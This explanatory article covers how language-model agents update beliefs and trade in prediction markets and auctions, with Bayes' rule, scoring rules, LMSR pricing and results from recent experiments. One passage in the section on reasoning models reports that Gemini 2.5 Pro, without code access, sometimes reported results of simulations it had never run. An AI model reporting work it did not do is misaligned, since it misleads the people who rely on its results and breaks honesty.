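# How well language model agents update beliefs when trading in prediction and asset markets

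## What a market asks of a trader's beliefs

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on a future event. A typical contract pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a trader who gives the event a 75% chance expects to profit by buying below 0.75 or selling above it. Such trading pushes the price towards what *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) describes as roughly a consensus forecast. Stock exchanges and auctions also turn beliefs into prices, but there people trade an asset or an object of uncertain value.

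Researchers now use language models as traders in all of these markets, and the practice has spread beyond research. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) notes that the American broker Robinhood announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts to automate trades. The question is whether a language model that trades changes its probability as much as the evidence warrants, and how an observer could tell.

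Here, a language model agent is a language model run by a program that repeatedly sends it a description of a situation and carries out its replies as trades or bids. "Belief" means only a probability, either the one the model states when prompted for it or the one its trade implies. These two probabilities often differ.

### From evidence to a probability

The standard of correct updating is Bayes' rule. It is easiest to use in terms of odds, which are the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation, so that 0.75 is odds of 3. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls the odds ratio rule, the odds after seeing some evidence are

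odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false).

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, and it measures the strength of the evidence.

In one of Galanis's experiments, three language models trade on whether a fictional company's profits will exceed 1 million. The answer is Yes if sales exceeded 1 million in at least two of three countries. Each country independently has a 50% chance of passing that mark, and each trader's private signal is the result for one country. Four of the eight equally likely combinations give Yes, so the odds of Yes start at 1. The first trader learns that country A passed the mark, which is true in three of the four Yes combinations and one of the four No combinations. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, so the new odds are 3 and the Bayesian benchmark (the probability that follows from the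 prior and the evidence) is 0.75.

A trader who stops at 0.60 has underreacted, and one who goes to 0.95 has overreacted. A probability of 0.95 is odds of 19 to 1, so the second trader has treated evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 as though the ratio were 19. Justifying 0.95 would take between two and three independent signals of the same strength.

### Scoring a stated probability

For most real events, nobody can calculate the probability by counting combinations, so a forecast of 0.75 can only be checked against whether the event happens. A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality, so researchers look at many forecasts together. A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. Calibration is not enough by itself, because someone who answers 0.5 to every question is perfectly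 calibrated if half the answers are Yes, but those forecasts don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, therefore also consider sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecasts are, and aim for the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated.

Scoring rules combine both qualities into one number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. A forecast of 0.75 scores 0.0625 if the event happens and 0.5625 if it does not. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both scores as defined here, although some authors flip the sign, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) points out.

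Both rules are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating exactly what he or she believes and in no other way. For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough. If the true probability is p and the forecaster reports r, the expected score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster can't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when r equals p. An equally natural-looking rule, the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, rewards exaggeration. If the true probability is 0.75, an honest report has an expected error of 0.375, while a report of 1 has an expected error of 0.25.

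The two proper rules can still disagree about which forecaster is worse. Suppose again that the true probability is 0.75, and compare the overconfident forecast of 0.95 with a forecast of 0.5. The overconfident forecast has a better expected Brier score (0.2275 against 0.25) but a worse expected logarithmic score (0.79 against 0.69), because the logarithmic score penalizes confident errors much more heavily. A model can therefore beat a forecast of 0.5 on the Brier score, which most forecasting studies report, and still lose money in a market built on the logarithmic score.

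That heavy punishment also distorts averages. Across the 1,772 markets of his first experiment, Galanis reports a very good median logarithmic error of 0.089 for the final price, but a terrible mean of 5.18. The mean is much higher because a minority of markets ended with prices near certainty on the wrong answer. Their errors would have been infinite if he had not capped each one at about 34.5. Gneiting and Raftery warn that, with either rule, scores can be compared directly only when they cover the same questions, since some sets of questions are easier than others.

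### A price that works like a scoring rule

Exchanges match buyers with sellers, which works badly when there are only a few traders, or just one. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, solved this by letting traders share a scoring rule. The market always has a current probability, which any trader may replace with a new one. Once the outcome is known, that trader receives the score of the new probability and pays the score of the old one. The trader's average profit is therefore the amount by which the change improved the forecast, and it is negative if the change made the forecast worse.

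In practice people buy and sell shares, and an automatic market maker sets the price. With the logarithmic rule this is the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR. The market maker keeps a running total of money taken in,

C(q) = b log(sum of exp(q_i/b)),

where q_i is the number of shares outstanding in outcome i and b is a constant. A purchase costs the difference between C after the trade and C before it. The price of Yes is exp(q_yes/b) divided by the sum of the same expression for Yes and No, so it is always between 0 and 1, and each share bought raises it a little.

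Suppose b = 100, the price starts at 0.50, and the trader from the example believes 0.75. Buying x shares of Yes multiplies the odds in the price by exp(x/100). Moving the price to 0.75 means tripling the odds, which takes 100 × log 3, or about 110 shares. C rises from 100 log 2 to 100 log 4, so the shares cost about 69. They pay 110 if the answer is Yes and nothing if it is No. If the belief is right, the expected payment is about 82 and the expected profit about 13. This purchase maximizes expected profit because each share costs less than its expected payment of 0.75 until the price reaches 0.75, and more after that.

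Suppose a trader in an LMSR market accepts the current price as the prior and trades until the price matches his updated belief. The number of shares he buys is then the liquidity parameter b times the logarithm of the likelihood ratio he assigned to the new evidence. This holds at any starting price, so the size of his trade directly measures how much weight he gave that evidence.

Here is how different stopping points turn out when the right probability is 0.75:

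| Price at which the trader stops | Shares bought | Cost (all lost if No) | Profit if Yes | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 41 | 22 | 18 | +8.1 |
| 0.75 | 110 | 69 | 41 | +13.1 |
| 0.95 | 294 | 230 | 64 | −9.4 |
| 0.995 | 534 | 465 | 69 | −65 |

Underreaction reduces profit but never produces an expected loss. Overreaction is also profitable up to a price of about 0.92, but beyond that losses grow quickly. The trader at 0.95 does not foresee the loss, because the trade has an expected profit of about 49 according to that trader's own beliefs.

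The last row is a real trade from a market whose record Galanis prints. The first trader, a language model, got the signal described above and correctly put the probability at 0.75 in its private note. It then bought 534 shares, reasoning that the resulting price of 0.995 was "still below my true belief". That was far too many shares for a belief of 0.75, and sizing a bet is a separate skill from updating a belief. The answer happened to be Yes, so the model came out 69 ahead. Profit in a single market is a poor guide to the quality of a belief, since the model made more here than it would have by trading correctly.

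The constant b determines how far a given purchase moves the price. If b is too small, buying a few shares moves the price sharply, and if it is too large, the price hardly moves. Chen and Pennock call the choice of b "more art than science". The constant also determines the most the operator can lose. With two outcomes that start at equal prices, this maximum is b log 2, or about 69 when b = 100. It matches the cost of the trade above only by coincidence.

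Inferring a trader's belief from a trade assumes that the trader cares only about average profit, has enough cash, and trades once. A cautious trader stops trading before the price reaches his belief. A trader who will get another turn may do better by bluffing, pushing the price the wrong way and profiting later when others follow, as Chen and Pennock explain. A price can therefore differ from the Bayesian benchmark without a mistake in reasoning. Galanis addresses this by running his markets under two instructions, one to maximise the current round's payoff and one to maximise the sum over all rounds.

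### Two other kinds of market

In a call auction, traders submit their orders at the same time and all trades in a round happen at one price. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) uses call auctions for a stock that pays a random dividend each round and converts to a fixed sum of cash at the end. Each order states a quantity and either the most the buyer will pay per share or the least the seller will accept. The program then picks the price at which the most shares change hands. A trader has to estimate the stock's fundamental value, which is what it is worth given its dividends and the interest rate, and also forecast its price. The price can differ from the fundamental value because buying an overpriced stock can be profitable if someone will pay more for it next round.

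In a sealed-bid auction each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others, and the highest bid wins. The winner pays that bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. When the object has the same unknown value for everyone, the winner is usually the bidder with the most optimistic estimate, so each bidder has to allow for what winning would imply about their own estimate. Bidders who neglect this are subject to the winner's curse.

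### Making a model into a trader

A language model has no memory between calls, so the program rebuilds the prompt each turn with everything the model needs to know about the market. In Galanis's markets, the prompt contains the question, the rules, the trader's private signal, an objective, the history of trades and comments, and the trader's cash and shares. It also lists how far various purchases would move the price, so a failure is less likely to be due to trouble calculating exponentials. The model that made the 534-share trade had such a list. The model replies in a fixed format with an action, a number of shares, a private note and, in markets that allow it, a public comment.

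The private note is the closest thing a trader has to a memory, because the program copies it into that trader's next prompt. Henning and colleagues give each trader two text files, one for plans and one for insights. The trader rewrites them every round and reads them in the next, along with its reflections on three practice rounds. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) shows the model only its own last two replies and a table of past prices. These choices by the experimenter affect what a result means. If a trader fails to carry out a plan over several rounds, it may be unable to plan, or its notes may no longer contain the plan.

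The experiments also differ in how much of the trade the model decides. Galanis lets the model choose the number of shares. Saxena and colleagues ask only for a forecast of the price and compute the market price from six forecasts by formula, so nobody trades. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) ask for an answer and a confidence, and a fixed rule bets a share of the trader's wealth equal to the gap between confidence and price. By design, the price in this market understates the confidence that traders report. For example, a trader with 100 in cash and a confidence of 0.75 spends 25 when the price is 0.50, which in an LMSR with b = 100 raises the price only to about 0.61.

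The studies also differ in who else is trading. Henning and colleagues fill some markets with 20 copies of one model and others with 24 traders, four from each of six models. Galanis uses teams of three traders, with a single model in eight of the teams and a mix of models in the other four. Copies of a model differ only in their signals, their histories and the randomness in how the model picks its words, so a market of 20 copies can be much closer to one trader than to 20. A mixed market is more like a real exchange, but it is harder to tell whose belief moved the price.

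### What to compare a trader with

The strictest comparison is with a rational benchmark. When the experimenter has designed the uncertainty, as in the three-country market, the first trader has a right answer, so a single reply can show an error and its size. The benchmark is weaker once traders learn from one another, because it then assumes that everyone is rational and knows that everyone else is. A rational first trader in that market, trading for the current round, leaves the price at 0.75 or 0.25, depending on the signal. The second trader in the printed record faced a price of 0.995, which cannot occur under the theory, so the theory doesn't specify what that trader should do. Sometimes there is also more than one rational answer. In the asset market of Saxena and colleagues, rational expectations allow both a constant price of 60 and a price whose distance above 60 grows by 5% every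 period.

Comparing models with human traders helps show whether a model that falls short of theory is trading badly or the theory is unrealistic. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith in which buyers and sellers, each knowing only their own limit price, call out offers until they trade. Theory predicts six trades a round at a price of 2.00. In the third round, markets made up of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had an average price of 1.96, close to the prediction, but averaged only three trades and realised 56% of the possible gains. Smith's human traders made five trades in that round, and their prices spread around 2.00 by 5.2%, compared with 18.6% for the model.

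A model can behave like human traders and still be wrong, for example by overpaying for an asset as they do. Humans and models are also rarely tested under identical conditions. Henning and colleagues gave their human subjects a 20-second limit for entering orders and a short gambling task between rounds, but the models had neither. Struski and colleagues compare averages over ten model runs with one human session from 1962. A classic experiment may also be in a model's training data, so a good result could be recall; Saxena and colleagues run a separate check for this.

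The usual benchmark for real events is the live market price, which is hard to beat. Hanson cites a count in which the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange for election contracts, came closer to the result than major polls in 451 of 591 comparisons. A model that makes money against such a price, after costs and over many events, has information that the other traders lacked. Matching the price shows much less, since the model may have copied it from the prompt or a news story. Market prices can also miss information. Galanis cites a study of 664 experimental markets, by Page and Siemroth, in which prices reflected almost all public information but less than half of what traders knew privately.

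It also takes many questions to show that a model forecasts better than a live market. Suppose the market price is 0.60 on every question, the model says 0.75, and the true probability is 0.75. The model's expected advantage in Brier score is 0.0225 per question, but the standard deviation of that advantage on a single question is about 0.13. The average advantage therefore reaches twice its standard error only after roughly 130 independent questions. Most forecasters have a far smaller edge than fifteen points over a busy market, and a smaller edge takes more questions to detect.

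## Updating on evidence outside a market

A trader's profit depends on both its beliefs and its trades, so it helps to test the beliefs separately. In the experiments below, researchers give a language model evidence, with no price to copy and nobody trading against it, and compare its probability with the Bayesian benchmark. Models that answer immediately usually update in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Newer models that reason at length before answering come close to the benchmark when the problem specifies how strong each piece of evidence is, but they can still overreact when they have to judge the strength themselves.

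### Reading a probability off a model

A researcher can get a probability from a language model by prompting it for a number. They can also use the probabilities the model assigns, at each step of producing text, to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. For example, they can stop the text at "I flipped a coin and it landed on", read off the probabilities of "heads" and "tails", and rescale them to sum to 1.

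Reading a model's token probabilities and asking it to state a probability can give different answers. Token probabilities describe text, and "heads" may be the more common continuation for reasons unrelated to coins. They also capture the model's immediate answer, whereas a model that writes a number can calculate first. Depending on how the question is worded, token probabilities may also reflect the model's choice of answer rather than its belief. When asked to "predict the next flip", a model that has learned to give the best answer may put nearly all its probability on "heads", even if it would state a 75% chance when asked for one.

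The probabilities a model states can depend on the order of the questions. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that two language models, one of them GPT-4o, gave nearly Bayesian answers in a task about doctors and nurses, but that changing the order shifted their answers more than it shifted people's. Token probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models, so studies that rely on them mostly use small models with published parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). An agent in a market acts through the text it writes, so its stated probabilities are a closer guide to its trades than its token probabilities are.

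### Telling the faults apart

Suppose a coin is equally likely to land heads 75% of the time or 25% of the time. It is flipped three times and lands heads, heads, tails. Each head triples the odds that the coin is biased toward heads, and each tail divides them by three. The table gives the probability of a heads bias after each flip, for a correct model and for models with one fault each.

| Fault | What the model does | After heads | After heads again | After tails |
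|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Multiplies or divides the odds by 3 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Wrong prior | Starts at 0.67 instead of 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Too little weight on evidence | Uses 1.73 instead of 3 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Too much weight on evidence | Uses 9 instead of 3 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Order effect | Halves the logarithm of the old odds before each new flip | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
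| Inconsistent answers | Gives a different answer if the question names the other coin | 0.75 or 0.60 | 0.90 or 0.80 | 0.75 or 0.60 |

Researchers can rarely identify the fault from a single answer. A model at 0.86 after one head may have started at 0.67 and updated correctly, or started at 0.50 and treated the head as evidence twice as strong as it was. Researchers can distinguish these cases only if they know the model's probability before the flip. They can detect an order effect by presenting the same flips in a different order. With tails first, the forgetful model in the table ends at 0.80 instead of 0.43. They can detect inconsistency by asking about the same thing in two ways.

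The faults also affect trading profits differently. A trader who accepts the current price as the prior doesn't need a good prior of its own, but errors in weighing evidence directly affect the size of the trade. In the earlier LMSR example, halving the weight on the evidence reduces expected profit from 13.1 to 10.0, and doubling it reduces the profit to 3.8.

### Coin flips

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, used token probabilities to test small open models, most with between 2 and 8 billion parameters. Across 50 wordings of the coin-flip prompt, every model's prior favoured heads. When the prompt stated the coin's percentage of heads, models trained only to predict text largely ignored it and still gave heads a probability of about 60–80%. Versions further trained to follow instructions did somewhat better, mainly when the stated percentage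 was 0% or 100%.

Showing the models actual flips worked much better than describing the coin. Three flips in the prompt brought their probabilities noticeably closer to the true ones, although even 100 flips did not make them match exactly. Model size made little difference. Within Pythia, a family of models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the largest model was often worse than smaller ones at using the flips.

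Gupta and colleagues studied individual updates using sequences in which the coin landed heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and 25% of the time for the next 50. A standard Bayesian who assumes the coin's bias never changes counts heads and tails, adding 1 to the matching count after each flip. The researchers allowed for forgetting by multiplying both counts by a number γ before each addition, where γ = 1 means nothing is forgotten. The best-fitting values ranged from 0.31 for Gemma-2-2B-Instruct to 0.91 for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

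Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the models' errors to poor priors and consider the updates roughly Bayesian. The γ values suggest the updates are less Bayesian than that. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the best fit was 0.47, which in a long sequence gives the latest flip more than half of the weight, while a Bayesian who has seen 100 flips of a fixed coin gives each of them about 1%. The coin in this experiment did change, however, so it was useful to discount older flips somewhat. The fits don't show how quickly the same models would discount older flips if told the coin was fixed.

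Zhang and colleagues (2025) found similar forgetting in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*. Models discounted older evidence at rates that varied with their architecture, though their priors were more faulty than their updating. *LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization* (2025) argues that such order effects violate a basic requirement of Bayesian updating, even if a model's answers are about right on average across many orderings. That average is of little help to a trader, who sees the evidence in only one order.

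### Too little and too much

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tracked models' beliefs over many turns of a conversation, which is closer to how a trader receives news. They tested seven instruction-following models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. After each new piece of evidence, they gave the model a multiple-choice question and read the token probabilities of the options. They repeated each question with the options in different positions, because models tend to favour certain positions.

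The first task again used a coin of unknown bias. The models saw 100 flips of coins that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Samanta and colleagues compared them with a rational reasoner that starts with every bias equally likely, so after n flips with h heads, its probability of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2), or 0.67 after three heads in four flips.

All the models tended to move in the right direction, and the larger ones distinguished the three coins more clearly. But the smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while the larger ones often overshot towards 0 or 1. Part of this overshooting may come from the question, "Predict the next flip", because a larger model may simply be better at picking the more likely side. Small models also gave visibly different answers when all the flips arrived in one prompt instead of one per turn. This difference shrank in larger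 models, but their overshooting remained.

The second task required a forecast based on an inferred fact. The model received descriptions of four types of film viewer, then saw 50 ratings from one unknown viewer, with the film titles removed. It had to say which type the viewer was and how that viewer would rate another film. Samanta and colleagues measured the total variation distance between the model's probabilities and the Bayesian ones, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 100 is no overlap, the results for the Qwen models were:

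| Parameters | Distance for viewer type | Distance for the new rating |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| 7 billion | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| 14 billion | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| 32 billion | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The larger models were better at working out who the viewer was but worse at matching the Bayesian forecast for the rating. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because the descriptions gave only each type's average rating for every film, while the Bayesian forecast used how often each type gave one star, two stars and so on. A model that puts most of its probability on the average rating will look overconfident by that standard. But models of every size lacked the same information, so this doesn't by itself explain why the forecasts got worse with scale.

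Two more tasks used stories instead of numbers. In one, models read 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a conflict. Models gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault when they discussed the case with a simulated poster than when they only read the same facts. Larger models corrected much of this bias as they received more facts. In the other task, models judged the urgency of medical cases. Even when the patient described the symptoms accurately, the models got between 54% and 95% of the "urgent" cases wrong, often by calling them emergencies. Neither task has an exact Bayesian answer, so Samanta and colleagues compared the models' answers with the forum's verdicts and the labels in the medical dataset.

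### Checking a model against its own probabilities

Most evidence in real markets has no agreed likelihood ratio. Researchers can still check whether a model's update fits the model's own view of the evidence. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?*, did this with the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. For a pair of competing claims and a piece of evidence, they read three things off the model's token probabilities: the odds between the claims before the evidence, the odds after it, and the probability of the evidence under each claim. This gives two numbers:

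expected update = log(probability of the evidence under claim 1 ÷ probability under claim 2)

observed update = log(odds after the evidence) − log(odds before it)

The two are equal for a perfect Bayesian. The coefficient is their correlation across 6,460 combinations of claims, evidence and conversation history, which the researchers generated with GPT-4o.

Larger models were more coherent. In the Llama 3 family, the coefficient was 0.66 for the model with 1.2 billion parameters and 0.74 for the one with 8 billion. Across all the models, the correlation between the coefficient and the logarithm of the parameter count was 0.906. This trend may not extend to the models people use as trading agents, because the sample stops at about 14 billion parameters and includes only models trained solely to predict text.

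A model can have a high correlation coefficient and still update too little, because correlation ignores scale. If it always moves half as far as it should, its correlation can still be 1. Imran and colleagues therefore also report the slope of observed on expected updates, which was below 0.5 for every model in their table. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a slope of 0.46, so evidence that should move a probability from 0.50 to 0.75 would move it to about 0.62. Some of the apparent under-updating may be an artefact, since noise in the measured likelihoods also flattens the slope.

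An earlier online summary of *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* gives the opposite result on model size from the July 2025 version. The summary used a measure of error, the Bayesian Coherence Error, instead of a correlation. The result can reverse because, as the July 2025 version explains, measures of error can penalize models for making more confident predictions. If a model's updates all become larger, the absolute gaps between expected and observed updates can grow even while the two become more closely correlated. Citations of the effect of size are therefore clearer if they name the measure used.

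*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used the coefficient to compare the probabilities that models stated while playing games with beliefs decoded from their internal activity. In the early rounds, the decoded beliefs updated in a much more Bayesian way than the stated probabilities. Both got worse as the games went on, and by round 10 of the simpler games the coefficient for the decoded beliefs was less than half its initial value.

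Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, use a different measure, the information processing gap, which Chen and colleagues define as the deviation from Bayesian updating. The idea goes back to Arnold Zellner, who in 1988 treated any method of updating as a rule that turns input information (a prior and some evidence) into output information (a posterior, the probability after the evidence). As *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) explains, Bayes' rule is the only such rule that neither loses nor adds information on Zellner's measure. If q is the model's posterior for each hypothesis and b is the posterior that follows from the model's own prior and likelihoods, the gap in Zellner's framework is

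sum of q log(q/b).

The gap is zero only if the two posteriors agree. If a model gives a claim a prior of 0.50 and the evidence a likelihood ratio of 3, Bayes' rule gives a posterior b of 0.75. The gap is then 0.054 if the model states 0.60 and 0.144 if it states 0.95.

Chen and colleagues tried several ways of having models incorporate evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, and others produced updates that seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. Surprisingly, the rules of thumb often did better on the actual task than exact Bayesian calculation from the model's own probabilities. The researchers conclude that the models' probabilities are inaccurate. Applying Bayes' rule correctly to an inaccurate likelihood gives an inaccurate answer, and the gap between a model's update and the one its own probabilities imply doesn't measure that error. In the coin example, a model that wrongly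 assigns a head a likelihood ratio of 9 and multiplies the odds by exactly 9 has a gap of zero.

### Training on a Bayesian's guesses

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can learn from examples to update better, using a flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then learns which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, stops and price, and the 624 possible users have different preferences. A program that applies Bayes' rule to those preferences picks the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

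Without special training, most models barely learned from the user. Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51%. People did not do well either, going from 39% to 47%. Neither telling the models to reason step by step nor extending the conversation to 30 rounds made a meaningful difference. Van Steenkiste and Linzen write in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (2026) that models without this training often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

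Qiu and colleagues then trained three models on example conversations, all about flights. One version of each model learned from an assistant that always recommended the right flight. Another learned from the Bayesian program, whose recommendations were often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows final-round accuracy in per cent for Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, in that order.

| Task | No special training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
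|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37, 38, 37 | 61, 62, 53 | 76, 75, 68 |
| Hotels | 37, 41, 36 | 53, 56, 48 | 66, 65, 59 |
| Web shopping | 54, 59, 43 | 61, 63, 66 | 73, 70, 69 |

Training on the Bayesian's guesses worked better than training on the correct answers. A likely reason is that the guesses depend only on evidence the model can also see. In the first round, the conversation contains no evidence of what the user wants, so a model trained on correct answers has to imitate knowledge it can't have.

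The skill carried over to new tasks, most convincingly to web shopping, where the products were real and their descriptions were free text. The results with 500 human users were weaker. The trained models improved from round to round, but the untrained ones did well from the start because most people have predictable preferences, such as low prices. In all these tasks, the models had to infer what somebody likes from what they choose, and Qiu and colleagues did not test them on news, stated probabilities or bets.

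*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined what the same models had learned. Gemma trained on Bayesian guesses made the same recommendation as the Bayesian program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. Reordering the evidence made no significant difference to either. The researchers could also decode approximate beliefs about the user's preferences from the middle layers of the network. When they applied the Bayesian program's decision rule to those beliefs, they found that the version trained on correct answers had information about the user that it was not using in its recommendations. Some of its errors therefore arose when it chose a recommendation, after it had updated its beliefs.

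### Models that reason before answering

The models in these experiments are mostly small and old, and the token-probability tests don't let them work through a calculation before answering. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested newer models with and without their built-in reasoning mode, in which the model writes out long working before it answers. In the main test, ProteinWorld, which is set in an invented science, the model chooses among six experiments to identify which of eight classes a protein belongs to. The prompt gives the prior and the exact probabilities linking classes to results. The names and numbers are new in every world, so the model can't answer from memory.

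Without reasoning, all five models drifted far from the Bayesian benchmark within a few experiments. The probability they gave the true class ended more than 30 percentage points below that given by a Bayesian program running its own experiments. With reasoning on, the three models that had a reasoning mode came close to the exact answer however many experiments they had seen, and Gemma-4-31B matched the Bayesian program. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) also found that extended reasoning greatly improved what models inferred from evidence, but only modestly improved their choice of which evidence to collect.

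Filbry and colleagues made a harder version that has no exact formula and needs simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for simulation, but when it couldn't run code, it sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the benchmark. This problem is easy to fix in a trading agent, because the program that runs the agent can also run the code it writes.

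Inconsistency between conversations was harder to fix. Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring above two different thresholds, and checked whether the answers obeyed the basic rules of probability. When they asked in separate conversations, the answers broke the rules in more than half of cases for almost every combination of model and rule. Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of cases and Gemma-4-31B in one case out of 30. An agent can therefore contradict itself when its prompt omits its earlier forecasts, and other traders can profit from the contradiction.

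The newest model in the study, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, came out in April 2026. Models released since then will probably do at least as well on similar problems, but no tests of them seem to have been published yet.

The ProteinWorld prompt also supplies the likelihoods, so it doesn't test the step that Chen and colleagues found to be weak. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) studied reasoning models that had to judge the strength of the evidence themselves while searching through biochemical data. To detect overreaction without knowing the right answer, the study compared how much beliefs moved with how much uncertainty fell. A belief that goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and back to 0.5 has moved a lot without becoming any more certain. This can occasionally happen to a Bayesian, but on average a Bayesian's movement (the sum of squared changes) equals the reduction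 in uncertainty.

The reasoning models updated their beliefs too much, mostly at the first step, when the first data overrode most of their prior beliefs. Later updates were closer to the correct size. The models' choices largely agreed with their stated beliefs, so the overreaction was not just in how they phrased their answers. A trader with this fault would trade too heavily on the first news it received.

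## Working out what other traders know from prices

In the experiments above, researchers gave the model its evidence directly, but in a market, other traders hold much of the useful evidence and reveal it only through their trades. A trader who pushes a contract's price from 0.50 to 0.75 has probably seen favourable evidence, so anyone watching has a reason to update too.

How far a trader should update on a price depends on what the trader who set it could have seen. In the three-country market, the answer is Yes if at least two countries passed the sales mark. If a rational first trader sets the price at 0.75, that means country A passed. The second trader knows that country B passed and infers from the price that A did too, so this trader moves the price to 1, which leaves the third trader with nothing to add.

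The second trader has to know which country the first trader learned about and trust that the first trader priced the contract correctly. In harder markets, the third trader also has to work out what the second trader concluded from the first trader's price.

### When trading should reveal everything

If all traders reason perfectly, the price should eventually reflect everything they know, provided the contract is "separable". *Informational Substitutes* (2017) describes formal progress on this question as very slow until 2012, when the economist Michael Ostrovsky proved the result for markets built on any strictly proper scoring rule, including the LMSR. His theorem assumes fully rational traders who start from the same prior and take turns. For a separable contract, the price converges in every equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no trader gains by changing only their own) to the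 value that all their signals together imply, regardless of the starting price or how much weight traders put on future profits.

A contract is separable if trading can't get stuck at a wrong price. More exactly, there is no prior under which every trader would value the contract at the same price, whatever they had seen, while its true value was still uncertain.

Suppose two traders each see a different toss of a fair coin, and a contract pays 1 if the two tosses match. Whether a trader sees heads or tails, they think there is a 50% chance of a match, so the price stays at 0.50 even though the two traders together know the answer. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (2025) gives the theorem that, with a common prior, trading is sure to reveal the true value if and only if the contract is separable. If it is not, as here, traders can agree on a wrong value.

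Ostrovsky also found a test for whether a contract is separable. The test assigns each trader a number for each thing they might see, then adds up the numbers for what the traders actually see. The contract is separable if, for every price between 0 and 1, you can choose numbers that make this total positive whenever the contract is worth more than that price and negative whenever it is worth less. The matching coins fail this test because the totals for the two matching cases add up to the same number as the totals for the two non-matching cases, so the first two can't both be positive while the other two are both negative.

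The theorem holds even when traders bluff, because separability guarantees that some trader can expect to profit by moving the price as long as it is wrong. But the theorem allows unlimited rounds of trading and gives no rate of convergence. It also depends heavily on traders being fully rational.

### Four markets of rising difficulty

Galanis tested whether language models behave as the theorem predicts. All his markets use the three-country setting and an LMSR with b = 100, and each trader starts with £1,000. He varied the rules of the contract and who knows what to create four separable structures. The last column shows the correct prices after each of the first three trades, if everyone considers only the current round when trading and knows that everyone else does too.

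| Structure | Answer is Yes if | Each trader knows | Countries A, B, C | Correct prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two countries passed | One result | Yes, Yes, Yes | 0.75, 1, 1 |
| Medium | All three passed | One result | Yes, Yes, No | 0.25, 0.50, 0 |
| Hard | All three passed | One result | Yes, Yes, Yes | 0.25, 0.50, 1 |
| Very Hard | Exactly two passed | The two other results | Yes, Yes, Yes | 0.50, 0.50, 0 |

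In the Hard structure, traders can go wrong by looking at the direction of a price move instead of the price it reaches. The experimenter sets the opening price at 0.30, 0.50 or 0.70 without regard to the signals. The first trader learns that country A passed, which is good news, but B and C must pass too, so the correct price is 0.25 and the trader pushes the price down. Someone who reads every fall as bad news will conclude that A failed, but a failure in A would have sent the price to 0.

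The Very Hard structure requires much more reasoning. The first trader sees that B and C passed, so the answer is Yes only if A failed, and the price should be 0.50. From this price, the others learn only that at least one of B and C passed, because if both had failed, the first trader would have known the answer was No and set a price of 0.

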